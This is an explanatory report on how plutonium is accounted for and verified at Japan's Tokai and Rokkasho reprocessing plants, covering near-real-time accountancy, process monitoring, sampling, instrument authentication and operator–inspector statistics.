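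PNC and the IAEA had studied running balances at Tokai since 1978, but sources differ on when routine use began. *Meeting timeliness requirements in reprocessing plants*, an IAEA paper from the early 1990s, gives late 1990, while Ehinger and Johnson give 1991. Both dates could describe the same introduction, with the first balances late in 1990 and regular monthly evaluation from 1991.

The third date is 2000. Richet (2014), in *Near Real Time Accountancy at JNC-1*, an IAEA summary of experience at the whole Tokai site, gives the following order:

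| Facility at the Tokai site | Start of near-real-time accountancy, according to Richet |
|---|---:|
| Plutonium Fuel Production Facility, which makes mixed-oxide fuel | 1999 |
| Reprocessing plant | 2000 |
| Plutonium Fuel Facility, for fuel fabrication and research | 2007 |
| Plutonium Conversion Development Facility, which turns plutonium nitrate into mixed-oxide powder | 2014 |

Richet describes a system the IAEA could use to evaluate short-term balances at the site and at IAEA headquarters. Most likely, the reprocessing plant had kept monthly balances for about nine years before the IAEA brought it into this site-wide system. The complaints about the earlier software would have been a good reason for a change, but none of these sources explicitly states that one system replaced the other.

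The fuel production facility therefore came first only in the site-wide system. Inspections there were a heavy burden before the rules changed. Nagatani, Asano and colleagues, in *Integrated Safeguards for the Plutonium Fuel Production Facility (PFPF)*, explain that the operator stopped work for two days at each of 11 interim inventories a year, and for three days at the annual one. The 11 interim visits took 154 person-days of inspection. If the monthly balance for the pellet-making process came out within acceptable limits, inspectors could cut the number of items they measured to about a third. (Powder stuck in the gloveboxes remained a problem of its own.)

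### Short-notice inspections across the site

In 2004 the IAEA concluded that all nuclear material in Japan was in peaceful use, which allowed a different kind of inspection. JAEA's predecessor proposed weekly declarations, weekly balances and short-notice visits for the fuel production facility. The IAEA suggested extending the idea to the entire site, and the two sides agreed on the concept in March 2007.

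The new approach grouped material by type, even across buildings, because an operator short of material in one building might otherwise borrow some from another in time for the inspection. Plutonium nitrate in the reprocessing plant's product tanks and in the conversion facility's feed tanks, for example, belonged to the same "sector". Kikuchi, Iso and colleagues report in *The site approach* that operators declared flows and inventories weekly or monthly, at a suitable cut-off time. Unattended detectors measured nearly everything that crossed between sectors. Inspectors could enter a sector of their choice about two hours after giving notice, and the IAEA expected to do this 30 to 36 times a year.

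If the operator declared the inventory honestly after a theft, the balance would show a loss. The operator could make the figure match the books by declaring the missing material as present, but an inspector might arrive within hours and ask to measure it. Under the old monthly schedule, the operator would have known the date in advance and had time to prepare.

Nagatani and colleagues worked out a timetable that would let inspectors visit the fuel production facility without stopping it. Inspectors would give notice at 8:30 in the morning, and the operator would hand over a list of all items within 20 minutes. By 9:00, when material usually started to move, inspectors would have chosen what to measure, starting with items that the operator needed that day. If a chosen item was already in a glovebox, portable cameras would watch the box until the work was finished.

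The IAEA started a three-year trial of the site approach in 2008. Kikuchi and colleagues report that Japan's inspectors spent about 30% fewer person-days at the site than before, and they expected a similar reduction for the IAEA. They also thought that random visits would not be enough at a large plant without advanced instruments and frequent declarations. The trial could not show how well the approach worked for reprocessing, because the Tokai plant had stopped reprocessing fuel in 2007.

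### Closure and the final flush-out

Tokai had reprocessed 1,140 tonnes of spent fuel by 2007, when its operator, JAEA, suspended work to strengthen the buildings against earthquakes. JAEA meant to restart the plant, but decided in 2014 to close it because of the safety rules that followed the Fukushima accident. Decommissioning began in 2018, and JAEA expects it to take 70 years.

Uranium and plutonium remained in the equipment because the plant had stopped without a full clean-out. Kato, Shimizu and colleagues describe their removal, which began in June 2022, in *The Effort for the nuclear material recovery from the reprocessing process*. Workers first dissolved powder that had collected around the fuel-cutting machine. They then gathered the dilute plutonium nitrate left at the bottom of the product tanks, and finally turned the remaining uranium solution into oxide powder. The plutonium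 went into the high-level liquid waste instead of becoming product.

The accounts had to cover material moving along routes that the plant's designers had never intended. Some of the plutonium nitrate flowed backward from the product store into the process area, so JAEA, the Japanese regulator and the IAEA agreed to measure it in a different tank. During the first stage, JAEA still calculated a monthly MUF for the process area, but its usual way of estimating the solution in the equipment no longer worked. In normal operation the solution had flowed continuously at a fairly even concentration, so a sample from one place was a good guide to the solution nearby. Now the equipment already held nitric acid when the dissolved powder arrived, and rinsing solution followed the powder. A sample from upstream could therefore differ greatly from the solution downstream, so JAEA added a sampling point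 to correct the estimate.

The powder also affected the shipper-receiver difference. Reactor operators had included it in their figures for the fuel they shipped, but it had never reached Tokai's input tank, so it had added to the difference. This was part of the wider accounting gap at a plant that had once had to explain a 206 kg plutonium discrepancy. When the dissolved powder reached the tank, receipts exceeded shipments for that period, and the cumulative difference fell.

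Yamamoto, Horigome and colleagues (2025), in *Analysis of Uranium, Plutonium and Fission Product Nuclides in Process Solution*, report that workers dissolved the powder in ten batches of about 30 kg each. If it contained about 1% plutonium, like ordinary spent fuel, the ten batches held around 3 kg of plutonium. The laboratory measured the uranium and plutonium concentrations in the dissolved powder to within 0.13%, at two standard deviations. The uncertainty had lasted for years because no instrument could measure the powder where it lay, and workers had to sweep it up and dissolve it first.

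JAEA completed the flush-out in February 2024. It aimed to rinse the equipment until the solution contained less than 10 milligrams of plutonium per litre, and the solution from the last rinse of the plutonium nitrate equipment contained about 1 milligram per litre. Workers still have to rinse the process equipment with an alkaline solution before they dismantle it. After that, JAEA must confirm that the tanks it has declared empty contain no nuclear material before it can close the plant's accounts.

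## How is plutonium measured inside the running Rokkasho plant?

Rokkasho's designers planned for 800 tonnes of fuel a year, eight times as much as Tokai handled. At that rate, with fuel that is about 1% plutonium, an average of 22 kg of plutonium would pass through the plant every day, or one significant quantity (8 kg) about every nine hours.

The plant has never run commercially. Its operator, Japan Nuclear Fuel Limited (JNFL), tested it first with chemicals and natural uranium, then with spent fuel from 2006. This was still part of commissioning, the testing done before a plant enters service, although Durst and colleagues (2007) called it the start of hot operation.

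In June 2026, JNFL finished explaining the plant's design and construction plan to Japan's Nuclear Regulation Authority, more than half a year later than it had intended. 埼玉新聞's *再処理審査で原燃説明終了* (2026), a report in the regional newspaper Saitama Shimbun, describes the plant as still under construction. JNFL expected to need another three or four months, until September or October at the earliest, to prepare an amended application, and the end of the review was not in sight. The same month, Yamaguchi's *Reactor reboot at world's largest nuclear plant highlights flaws* (2026), an Associated Press article, described Japan's fuel recycling plan as stalled. The plant was still unfinished in mid-September, according to nuclear-news' *Japan aims to increase its reliance on nuclear power, but headwinds remain* (2026), which reprints a Japan Times article. Given JNFL's timetable, the plant was very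 probably still waiting for approval in December 2026.

The evidence on Rokkasho's measurements comes from commissioning tests. Inspectors and JNFL calibrated the tanks, measured volumes to within 0.05%, and put known amounts of plutonium into gloveboxes to adjust the neutron detectors. They have not yet had to keep a running balance over years of operation, with 8 tonnes of plutonium passing through the plant each year.

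### The LASCAR forum

When Japan decided in the 1980s to build Rokkasho, the IAEA had experience at only two much smaller plants, Tokai and a German plant at Karlsruhe. Karlsruhe produced about 300 kg of plutonium a year, an amount Rokkasho would separate in two weeks at full capacity. Specialists in several countries doubted that the IAEA could safeguard a plant of this size.

In response, more than 50 experts met between 1988 and 1992 in a forum called Large Scale Reprocessing (LASCAR), funded largely by Japan's government. They came from France, Germany, Japan, the United Kingdom, the United States, the European Commission and the IAEA. *Designing and Operating for Safeguards* (Johnson and Ehinger, 2010) credits the forum with recognizing that inspectors' measurements would not be sensitive or reliable enough to detect the loss of one significant quantity in time.

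The earlier estimates for a plant of this size support that finding, since even with accurate flow measurements the threshold of a monthly balance stayed above 8 kg. The forum also doubted that measurements could reveal misuse of the plant. For example, if an operator processed undeclared fuel and removed all the plutonium from it, the declared material could still balance.

LASCAR recommended combining near-real-time accountancy with better measurements and unattended instruments that follow the material between inventories. It also recommended seals and cameras wherever possible, an on-site laboratory, and sharing the operator's instruments where inspectors had no room or money for their own. According to Ehinger and Johnson, some of these measures were more expensive and technically harder than the forum had expected.

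### Following the solution between inventories

Johnson and Ehinger call process monitoring the "center piece" of the IAEA's approach at Rokkasho. The IAEA tracks tank levels, densities, flows and radiation to see whether the plant runs as its operator has declared. The idea started at Karlsruhe, where inspectors copied the readings of 25 tanks by hand from paper chart recorders and used them to resolve discrepancies in the accounts.

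Monitoring helps because it can check one transfer at a time. Take two invented tanks of plutonium nitrate, with 200 grams of plutonium per litre. The operator pumps 300 litres out of tank A, which falls from 500 litres to 200, and into tank B, which should rise from 200 litres to 500. If each of the four volume readings has an independent error of 0.05%, their combined error is:

√(0.25² + 0.1² + 0.1² + 0.25²) ≈ 0.38 litres

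That is about 76 grams of plutonium. If someone draws off 5 litres on the way, containing 1 kg of plutonium, tank B gains only 295 litres, and the mismatch is 13 times the error. A loss of 1 kg would usually go unnoticed in a ten-day balance for the whole plant, where the threshold is around 10 kg.

A patient thief could instead take 0.4 litres from each of 100 transfers. The total loss would be 8 kg, but each mismatch would be about as large as the normal error. Inspectors could still find the loss by adding up the mismatches, because random errors partly cancel. But if the two tanks' calibrations differed slightly, that steady error would also build up in the sum, and inspectors might mistake the loss for part of it.

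At Rokkasho, software picks out events in the stream of readings, such as a tank emptying, and compares each with a reference pattern. It also matches the volume that leaves one tank with the volume that arrives in the next. In 2007, Durst and colleagues reported that the automatic analysis was not fully working and that inspectors still had to evaluate much of the data themselves. Two years later, Ehinger and Johnson described the software as highly developed and in routine use, so it had probably improved by then.

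Inspectors also track neptunium, another element in spent fuel. JNFL declares how much neptunium it expects in each process stream, including the waste, and inspectors compare samples with the declaration. If JNFL ran the chemistry differently than it had declared, the amount of neptunium in some streams might not match. Inspectors also use the samples to check whether anyone is separating neptunium itself.

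Johnson and Ehinger say that process monitoring gives inspectors "added assurance", but they do not estimate how likely the monitoring and the balances together are to reveal a loss of 8 kg. The case that Rokkasho can meet the IAEA's goal therefore depends partly on expert judgment. An inspector can calculate the chance that a balance will reveal a given loss, but calculating it for the whole system would require assumptions about how someone might take the plutonium.

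### The instruments along the route

More than 50 measuring and monitoring systems and about 70 surveillance cameras cover the plant, and together they produce about 2 gigabytes of data a day. Ehinger and Johnson list them in detail. These are the main ones, in the order in which the plutonium passes them:

| Place | Instruments | Information for inspectors |
|---|---|---|
| Spent-fuel pond | 12 overhead and 6 underwater cameras, 8 neutron and 8 gamma-ray detectors | Fuel arriving and transport casks leaving empty |
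| Shearing cells | 4 units that combine a camera with radiation detectors | Each assembly on its way to the shear |
| Cladding hulls | 3 neutron counters on each of two lines | Rough amount of plutonium left in the hulls |
| 12 most important process vessels | Inspectors' own high-precision pressure gauges | Level, density, and volume to ±0.05% |
| 80 other process vessels | Mainly industrial pressure gauges, whose signals inspectors share with JNFL | Level, density and volume, less precisely |
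| Powder gloveboxes | 142 neutron detectors | Plutonium in each glovebox |
| Temporary powder store | 18 neutron detectors on each of two lines | Number of containers and their plutonium |
| Product canisters | Neutron and gamma-ray detectors, load cell | Plutonium content, and weight to ±0.042% |

At the pond, the combination of detectors helps inspectors tell fuel from other radioactive objects. Spent fuel gives off both neutrons and gamma rays, while used control components give off only gamma rays. However, Durst and colleagues reported that this system did not verify the fuel as well as intended.

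The hull counters measure plutonium indirectly, by counting neutrons from curium-244, which is also present in spent fuel. The on-site laboratory supplies the ratio of plutonium to curium from a sample of the dissolved fuel. If that ratio is 300 to 1 and the counters find 0.02 grams of curium, the estimate is 6 grams of plutonium. But the solid bits of fuel left in the hulls may have a different ratio. If theirs is 250 to 1, the true amount is 5 grams. Specialists had not settled this question by 2009.

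JNFL's control system covers hundreds of vessels. After reviewing the design, the IAEA decided that slightly fewer than 100 of them mattered for safeguards. For the least important of these, it worked out its own equations from JNFL's calibration data. For more important vessels, inspectors watched at least one calibration run and recorded the data themselves. For the most important, they fully inspected three runs.

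Repeating the original calibrations will be difficult because staff often set up the equipment inside shielded cells that would be closed once the plant was operating. To recalibrate, staff will have to send liquid in from outside, partly through pipes that the original calibrations did not use. Frequent recalibration could improve the yearly balance, but Rokkasho's layout makes recalibration slow. Ehinger and Johnson recommend that future plants have permanent calibration equipment.

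JNFL prepared for the input accountancy tank with unusual care, and an exact copy was tested at a demonstration facility before the real one was built. A small design fault still spoiled the real tank's measurements. In the finished plant, metal sheaths held the tank's dip tubes steady while the solution was being mixed. During tests before any spent fuel arrived, air bubbles collected under the sheaths and caused false pressure readings. At the IAEA's request, JNFL had to cut the sheaths away, which took a lot of time and money.

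### Volume is only half the measurement

The gauges on the 12 key vessels are about as accurate as any in the IAEA's target values, but they measure only the amount of liquid. To calculate how much plutonium a vessel holds, the operator also needs the plutonium concentration. A tank with 500 litres of solution at 200 grams per litre, for example, contains 100 kg of plutonium. A 0.05% error in the volume would change the calculated amount by 50 grams, while a 1% error in the concentration would change it by 1 kg.

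Density gives some information about plutonium concentration, because dissolved plutonium makes the solution denser. But uranium and nitric acid also make it denser, temperature changes affect it too, and the gauges cannot separate these effects.

Suppose someone removes 5 litres of solution containing 1 kg of plutonium from this tank and replaces it with 5 litres of nitric acid. The level stays the same. If the plutonium solution has a density of 1.4 kg per litre and the acid 1.1, the density of the mixture falls by about 0.2%. This is about three times the random error of comparing two density readings at the IAEA's target of 0.05%, so inspectors would probably notice the drop. But if the replacement is a uranium solution with a density of 1.4 kg per litre, neither level nor density changes.

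A laboratory sample would show 198 grams of plutonium per litre instead of 200. This 1% difference is more than three times the combined error the IAEA expects from sampling and titration, so the laboratory would probably detect the substitution that the gauges missed.

Durst and colleagues considered remote monitoring of a reprocessing plant impossible without instruments that could measure plutonium concentration in the process itself to within 1%. With such an instrument, inspectors could quickly tell if a tank held uranium instead of plutonium, or if someone had replaced a tenth of the solution. They could not reliably detect a 1% substitution, so they would still need samples for a precise measurement.

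### Why inspectors check the inventory every ten days

JNFL takes its samples by remote control. Rokkasho has 23 sampling benches in six buildings, and each bench can serve up to 24 vessels. At the bench, a needle pierces the seal of an evacuated plastic vial, and the vacuum draws in solution from the chosen vessel. The vial then travels to the laboratory through a pneumatic tube at 20 metres per second.

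Transport is fast, but the system has limited ability to sample several vessels at once, and staff have to program it well in advance. So inspectors cannot get enough random samples at a monthly cut-off time to verify the whole inventory. Johnson and Ehinger explain that the IAEA responded by verifying the material in process about every ten days, with fewer samples each time.

An invented example shows what inspectors gain. Suppose 20 tanks contain plutonium and the operator has falsified the figures for two of them. Inspectors choose tanks at random, and any sample from a falsified tank exposes it:

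| Samples | Chance of catching a falsified tank |
|---|---:|
| 4 tanks, once a month | 37% |
| 4 tanks, three times a month | 75% |
| 12 tanks, once a month | 85% |

Three small rounds are nearly as good as one large one if two tanks have false figures every time. If the operator needs to falsify the figures at only one of the three cut-off times, the chance is again 37%. Samples must also be planned in advance, which makes surprise sampling harder.

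Durst and colleagues give a different reason for the short interval. They write that a 30-day balance did not seem able to detect a loss of 8 kg at Rokkasho, so the IAEA planned to evaluate balances every seven to ten days and use solution monitoring as well. In the earlier example, however, shortening the interval from a month to ten days helped much less when the flow measurements were accurate. So if Rokkasho's flow measurements meet the IAEA's targets, the limits of the sampling system are the stronger reason for checking every ten days.

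The shorter interval also gives inspectors time to react. If a loss occurs just after one inventory, the next comes ten days later, which leaves about 20 days of the IAEA's month to analyze samples and investigate. The analysis can use up some of that time. Durst and colleagues found that inspectors had difficulty getting results promptly, even with a laboratory on the site, because there were so many samples.

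JNFL has to be equally quick, because a ten-day balance needs an almost immediate figure for the plutonium everywhere in the plant, even if some of the measurements come from ordinary process-control instruments. JNFL planned and simulated the procedure extensively. As at Tokai, it chooses a cut-off time when most of the plutonium is in tanks whose contents inspectors can verify.

### Estimating what is in the columns and the evaporator

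At the cut-off time, some of the plutonium is always in the pulsed columns or the plutonium evaporator, not in a suitable tank. Both work continuously, so the amount of plutonium in them changes with the flows and concentrations. For example, 50 litres of solution in the evaporator contains 2.5 kg of plutonium at 50 grams per litre and 12.5 kg at 250 grams per litre. Bubbles in the boiling liquid would also make its level and density harder to measure.

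JNFL built a test facility with scale models of a pulsed column and a continuous plutonium evaporator. It used them to develop and check algorithms that estimate the contents of the real equipment from instrument readings. Engineers can stop and drain a model after a run to compare the estimate with what was inside. Doing this at Rokkasho would interrupt production.

The algorithms need to be quite accurate. For the threshold to come down to 8 kg, each inventory can be off by only about 1.7 kg, even with perfect flow measurements. If Rokkasho's columns, evaporators and similar equipment held 30 kg of plutonium, like those of the 1983 workshop's imaginary plant, a 6% error in the estimate would leave no allowance for errors in the tanks and gloveboxes. The estimates at Barnwell were off by about 10% for four columns together, so the method used there would not have been accurate enough.

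As with a tank gauge, a constant error cancels between the opening and closing inventories. The estimates are therefore most reliable for a balance when the plant runs steadily and least reliable around startups, shutdowns and disturbances. Durst and colleagues warn that measurement systems perform very differently in small and very large facilities, so good results from a model do not guarantee the same accuracy in full-sized equipment.

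Neutron detectors mounted on the extraction equipment give inspectors some independent information about this part of the plant. The contents of pipes are harder to work out from a model. Johnson and Ehinger advise designers to build compact plants without unnecessary piping.

### Measuring powder through the wall of a glovebox

Pressure gauges can't measure the plutonium once the plant has turned the solution into mixed-oxide powder. The powder passes through a series of gloveboxes, and some of it sticks to the equipment. JNFL cannot remove and weigh all the powder every ten days without stopping work.

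The 142 neutron detectors on the gloveboxes measure the powder in place. Neutrons pass through the glovebox wall, and more plutonium generally means more neutrons. The rate also depends on the mixture of plutonium isotopes, since some give off far more neutrons than others. JNFL knows the mixture from samples of the solution that went into the conversion process.

A detector also picks up neutrons from neighboring boxes, so a computer has to work out the distribution from many detectors together. In a simplified case with two boxes, suppose each detector responds fully to its own box and one-fifth as strongly to the other. If the boxes contain *a* and *b* kilograms of plutonium, and the detectors show the equivalent of 3.4 and 2.6 kg, then:

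a + 0.2b = 3.4

0.2a + b = 2.6

The only solution is 3 kg in the first box and 2 kg in the second. Adding the two readings would have given 6 kg, 1 kg more than the boxes contain.

The detectors run continuously, so inspectors can also use them to follow the powder through the process between inventories. At the yearly inventory, the detectors show whether staff have cleaned out the gloveboxes and how much holdup is left.

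Finished powder goes into cans, and three cans go into each product canister. A load cell (an electronic scale) weighs the canister empty and again when full. Neutron detectors then measure the plutonium. They are arranged in two rings that respond differently to moisture, because water in the powder would otherwise distort the result. Three gamma-ray detectors check the isotopes, and a camera reads the canister's number.

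The scale is very precise, but if someone replaced mixed oxide with the same weight of uranium oxide, the neutron count would show the change and the scale would not.

Neutron detectors and eight cameras then track each canister along two routes to the store, where two independent sets of surveillance equipment and seals cover it. As long as at least one set works properly, inspectors do not have to repeat the measurement at every inventory.

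### Automated analysis at J-MOX

The powder will go next to J-MOX, a plant on the same site that will make it into fuel for power reactors. J-MOX is to handle up to 130 tonnes of uranium and plutonium a year in a fully automated process. JNFL began building it in 2010, stopped after the Fukushima accident in 2011, and resumed work on the main building in 2022. In *J-MOX Project*, an account by the IAEA, Japan's safeguards office and JNFL, Chew, Emmer and colleagues give the second half of 2024 as the target for completion, but they expected a delay because the regulator had not yet approved the installation of equipment.

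The plan for J-MOX includes more than 20 unattended systems for measuring plutonium and more than 50 cameras. They will send their data to a central server, where software will automatically evaluate the flows and inventories. This is meant to let inspectors follow or verify the material remotely and disrupt the plant less. At Rokkasho, by comparison, the IAEA had to keep inspectors on site at all times, and they spent a lot of time reviewing camera images even with special software.

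One of the planned programs, Near Real Time Data Analysis, shares the abbreviation NRTA with near-real-time accountancy. But it will evaluate data from instruments and cameras, which is closer to process monitoring than to closing a material balance. Inspectors will still verify plutonium in powder and other loose forms at interim inventories, and all the nuclear material once a year.

At J-MOX, the IAEA and its partners have tried to avoid the problems they had at Rokkasho, where different organizations developed separate systems that were difficult to combine. Since 2006 a joint committee has reviewed the requirements, designs and test results for the equipment they will share. The partners have also standardized many of the components and much of the data-collection software. The glovebox detectors belong to JNFL, so the IAEA still had to work out how to split their signals securely and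 draw its own conclusions from them.

Chew and colleagues warn that, because of the delays, equipment may deteriorate in storage and software may be out of date by the time J-MOX opens. Rokkasho probably faces the same problem, since the instruments from its 2006 tests would now be about 20 years old.

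## How can inspectors rely on data that the operator supplies?

Most of the figures in a Rokkasho balance come from JNFL, the company whose plant the inspectors are checking. *Integrated International Safeguards Concepts For Fuel Reprocessing* (Hakkila, Gutmacher and colleagues, 1981) points out that an operator could hide a loss by overstating what is still in the plant, as well as by falsifying receipts or shipments. Inspectors can catch some false figures by comparing neighboring areas of the plant. If the operator adds 2 kg on paper to the plutonium leaving the process area, the product store's records have to show the same 2 kg arriving, and inspectors who measure the store's receipts can find that it isn't there.

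Inspectors therefore need some measurements that JNFL cannot alter. They also need JNFL to commit itself to its own figures before it sees theirs.

### One reading, from the tank to the inspectors' office

Suppose JNFL declares that a tank holds 500 litres of plutonium nitrate at the cut-off time, with 200 grams of plutonium per litre. If the tank is one of the 12 most important vessels, the inspectors' own pressure gauge connects directly to its dip tubes. A computer collects the readings, checks that the gauge is working, stores the data temporarily and sends them with a code that proves where they came from. For 80 other vessels, the gauge belongs to JNFL, and the inspectors receive a copy of its signal at their cabinet in the same building.

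Cables carry the data from these cabinets to a database and an evaluation station in the inspectors' office. *Installation of inspection data collection system at RRP* (2004) reports that the cabinets and the server were installed in 2003 and the cables in 2004, so this equipment was in place before the first tests with spent fuel in 2006.

The IAEA developed software, the integrated inspector information system, to combine instrument readings, laboratory results and JNFL's declarations. Ehinger and Johnson say such a system should review data automatically as they arrive, flag discrepancies, schedule changes and faulty instruments, and let an inspector open the readings behind any result. It should also have no physical connection to the plant's control systems, so that it can't interfere with them.

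If the inspectors' gauge in the example shows 499.9 litres, the difference from JNFL's figure is within the normal error. If it shows 495 litres, about 1 kg of plutonium needs explaining. An inspector might first check the gauge and the time of the reading, since a transfer could have begun just before the cut-off. The inspector might then check whether a neighboring tank gained 5 litres, and after that ask for a new sample. The IAEA calls any inconsistency in measurements, records or reports a "discrepancy", so the term does not imply that someone has taken plutonium.

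A case from 2023 shows how slow the follow-up can be. The Nuclear Material Control Center (NMCC), a foundation that carries out inspections for Japan's government, described it in *日本原燃株式会社 再処理工場 前処理建屋 燃料供給セル A 系における セル内照明の全消灯の発見及び原子力規制委員会への報告に関する遅れについて* (2023). On 28 January, JNFL switched off lights in a cell that feeds spent fuel to the shear to inspect an electrical panel. The backup lighting failed, and the cell was completely dark for about two hours.

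On 9 February the IAEA asked JNFL to investigate. It warned that the blackout might have interrupted the continuous monitoring of spent fuel in the plant's pools, in which case inspectors might have to verify the fuel again. The same day, NMCC reviewed its own monitoring data for 28 January and found the blackout. The evidence had been in that data for 12 days, longer than the ten days between Rokkasho's inventory checks.

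### What JNFL declares, and why it must declare first

Besides quantities, JNFL's declarations should include the measurements behind those quantities, schedules, and operating information such as equipment status. The IAEA's guide for plant designers adds process upsets, which are disturbances that might explain an unusual reading.

A schedule is useful because inspectors can check it without measuring any plutonium. If JNFL declares a transfer of 300 litres from tank A to tank B at two o'clock on Wednesday, the gauges should show tank A emptying and tank B filling at that time. If the transfer happened at three in the morning instead, JNFL would need to explain why, even if all 300 litres arrived.

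Under the IAEA's general policy, neither JNFL nor the Japanese state should receive the inspectors' measurements until JNFL has made its declaration. *Considerations for Joint Use of Equipment* (Tolk and Zendel, 2009) explains that an operator who knew the inspectors' result could adjust its declaration to exploit the error present in every measurement.

Suppose a tank holds 100.0 kg of plutonium, but the inspectors measure 100.6 kg. An operator who knew this could declare 100.6 kg. The two figures would agree, and the extra 0.6 kg on paper would hide a loss of 0.6 kg elsewhere in the plant. An operator who has to declare first does not know whether the inspectors' measurement will be too high or too low, so a false figure is as likely to widen the difference as to narrow it.

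Under the rule, JNFL has to produce its figures quickly, because inspectors must hold back their results until it does. The rule has less effect where both sides use the same instrument. JNFL can see the readings of its own gauges in the 80 shared vessels, and it prepares its declaration using the same glovebox neutron detectors that inspectors use to check it. If those detectors read 5% high, both figures will be 5% high and will still agree. The tests with known amounts of plutonium during commissioning were one protection against this, because both sides could compare their figures with the known amounts.

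### Protecting shared instruments

Tolk, of the US laboratory Sandia, and Zendel, of the IAEA, write that the equipment has to withstand a national government with expert staff, plenty of time and its own factories. This opponent knows everything about the equipment except the passwords and secret keys, can probably get a copy to practice on, and can reach every cable outside a sealed enclosure. Keeping the design secret would therefore offer little protection.

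The first protection is an enclosure that lets inspectors see afterwards if someone has tampered with it, though it may not stop a determined intruder. Tolk and Zendel say it has to cover the sensor and the cables as well as the electronics.

The second is data authentication. Before a reading leaves the enclosure, the equipment uses a secret key to calculate a code from the reading and the time. If someone later changes 495 litres to 500, the code no longer matches, and they cannot make a new one without the key. If someone resends yesterday's reading, the time shows that it is old. But the code protects the reading only after it has been measured. If someone puts shielding in front of a radiation detector, the equipment will produce a valid code for a false reading.

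Inspectors can also encrypt data or delay the operator's access to it. Tolk and Zendel would treat any data that leaves an enclosure unencrypted as already shared with the operator. They also want to keep the operator from learning when equipment has failed, since the operator could choose that moment for undeclared activity.

For the less important instruments, inspectors rely partly on comparison. If tank A has JNFL's gauge and tank B has the inspectors' own, a false reading in tank A will conflict with the reading in tank B as soon as solution moves between them. The IAEA's guide suggests that some sensors may not need authentication if inspectors can compare them with protected ones. Inspectors at Karlsruhe had already relied on such comparisons. The paper charts they copied had no protection, but Ehinger and Johnson point out that an operator would have had to falsify several recorders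 by hand and keep them consistent. A computer could probably falsify digital records consistently with much less effort, so a modern plant needs at least some gauges that the operator cannot influence.

Inspectors can also use simpler methods, such as connecting a portable pressure gauge, testing a cable for undeclared connections, or inspecting the facility at short notice.

### Samples and the joint laboratory

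Samples need similar protection, because a sample is useless if someone has swapped the vial or filled it from the wrong tank. JNFL owns the sampling system at Rokkasho, but the IAEA and the Japanese authorities modified it. The inspectors' empty vials start from a separate feeding machine, and JNFL gives the command to send them on a schedule the inspectors supply.

The inspectors' own sensors then track each vial through the pneumatic tubes to the sampling bench and on to the laboratory, and record how long each leg takes. At 20 metres per second, a 400-metre route takes about 20 seconds, so inspectors would question a vial that arrived after two minutes. The system also checks that each sampling point is still connected to the bench that JNFL declared.

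The vials go to an on-site laboratory that the IAEA runs jointly with NMCC. The European Community had earlier decided to put inspectors' laboratories at the large British and French plants, Sellafield and La Hague, because shipping samples elsewhere raised problems of safety, cost and delay. At Rokkasho, chemists can analyze larger liquid samples instead of the small dried ones that inspectors would otherwise send to the IAEA's laboratory near Vienna, and they can return leftover material to the plant. But the IAEA and NMCC must each be able to reach their own conclusion, so they need agreed controls on the samples, instruments and software.

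JNFL's own laboratory analyzes thousands of samples for the company's declarations. The IAEA and the Japanese authorities have reviewed the laboratory's methods with JNFL since 2012, according to *Technical Review of Operator's Destructive Analyses at the Rokkasho Reprocessing Plant* (Sato, Toervenyi and colleagues, 2014). The reviewers examine documents, watch demonstrations and compare JNFL's results with those of other laboratories, and they have given JNFL a series of recommendations. Such reviews address a problem that inspectors had at Tokai, where they lacked reliable figures for the operator's measurement errors.

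### Comparing the two sets of figures

Once both sides have measured the same material, inspectors can calculate the operator–inspector difference, D. They subtract their own figure from the operator's for each term in the balance, and add up the results with the same signs as in MUF. In this invented example the operator has hidden a loss by overstating the closing inventory:

| Kilograms of plutonium | Operator | Inspectors | Contribution to D |
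|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Opening inventory | 20.0 | 20.1 | −0.1 |
| Receipts | 100.0 | 99.8 | +0.2 |
| Shipments | 99.0 | 99.1 | +0.1 |
| Closing inventory | 21.0 | 18.2 | −2.8 |
| **Result** | **MUF = 0.0** | **2.6** | **D = −2.6** |

The operator's MUF is zero, so the balance looks perfect. Subtracting D gives the corrected figure, MUF − D = 0 − (−2.6) = 2.6 kg. In this example, that is the balance the inspectors would have drawn up themselves. In practice, they measure only some of the items and scale up the differences. For example, if they check five of 20 similar tanks and find the declared figures 0.1 kg too high on average, they estimate that the declared total for all 20 is 2 kg too high.

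MUF − D has a drawback. It replaces the operator's measurements with the inspectors', which are often less precise, and if the operator is honest this wastes good data. The alternative is a weighted combination of MUF and D. Suppose the operator's balance has a standard deviation of 2 kg and the inspectors' balance one of 3 kg, with independent errors. One way to combine them is to weight each balance by the inverse of its variance (the square of its standard deviation):

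Z = (9/13) × MUF + (4/13) × (MUF − D) = MUF − (4/13) × D

The standard deviation of Z is about 1.7 kg, smaller than that of either balance alone. If 8 kg is missing and inspectors accept a 5% false-alarm rate, the chance of an alarm depends on how much of the loss the operator has covered with false figures:

| Test | None covered | Half covered | All covered |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| MUF alone | 99% | 64% | 5% |
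| D alone | 5% | 30% | 72% |
| MUF − D | 85% | 85% | 85% |
| Z | over 99% | 93% | 43% |

MUF − D gives the same protection whatever the operator does. Z is better against a partly hidden loss but worse against a completely hidden one, and an operator who knew the test would hide the whole loss. For a single balance, MUF − D is therefore the safer choice in this example.

In *Verification of the near real time accountancy data* (1983), Avenhaus and colleagues, at the German armed forces' university in Munich, looked for the test with the best overall chance of detecting a diversion over several periods. They found that, for a series of balances, a combination of MUF and D, weighted by their variances, does better than MUF − D. The statistician Jaech had proposed this combination some years before.

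The paper takes into account that false figures have to be consistent with each other. An operator who overstates one closing inventory has to overstate the next one as well, or the loss will appear as material unaccounted for (MUF). The second overstatement gives inspectors another chance to discover by measurement that the material is missing. The test with the best overall chance of detection may not be the fastest, so the paper treats the choice of test as a compromise between chance and speed of detection.

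Hakkila and colleagues estimated how much the chance of detecting a removal falls when inspectors have to allow for falsification. In the chemical process area at Barnwell, a removal of 8 kg in seven days had a 97% chance of detection if inspectors used only their own data. If they used the operator's unverified data and also tested for falsification, the chance was only slightly lower, at 94%. The amount of plutonium mattered far more. In a store designed for 9.9 tonnes, the chance was only 26% even with the inspectors' own data, but it rose to 99% if the store held 1 tonne.

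These estimates assume that inspectors measure as accurately as the operator and that nobody has tampered with their data. Hakkila and colleagues could not quantify the second assumption. In a rough formula for the whole system, they multiply the assurance from accounting by the assurance that the inspectors' data are genuine. If the first is 94% and the second only 50%, accounting contributes 47%. Better statistics could raise that to at most 50%, so the instruments also need protection against tampering.

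### Should inspectors share instruments or own them?

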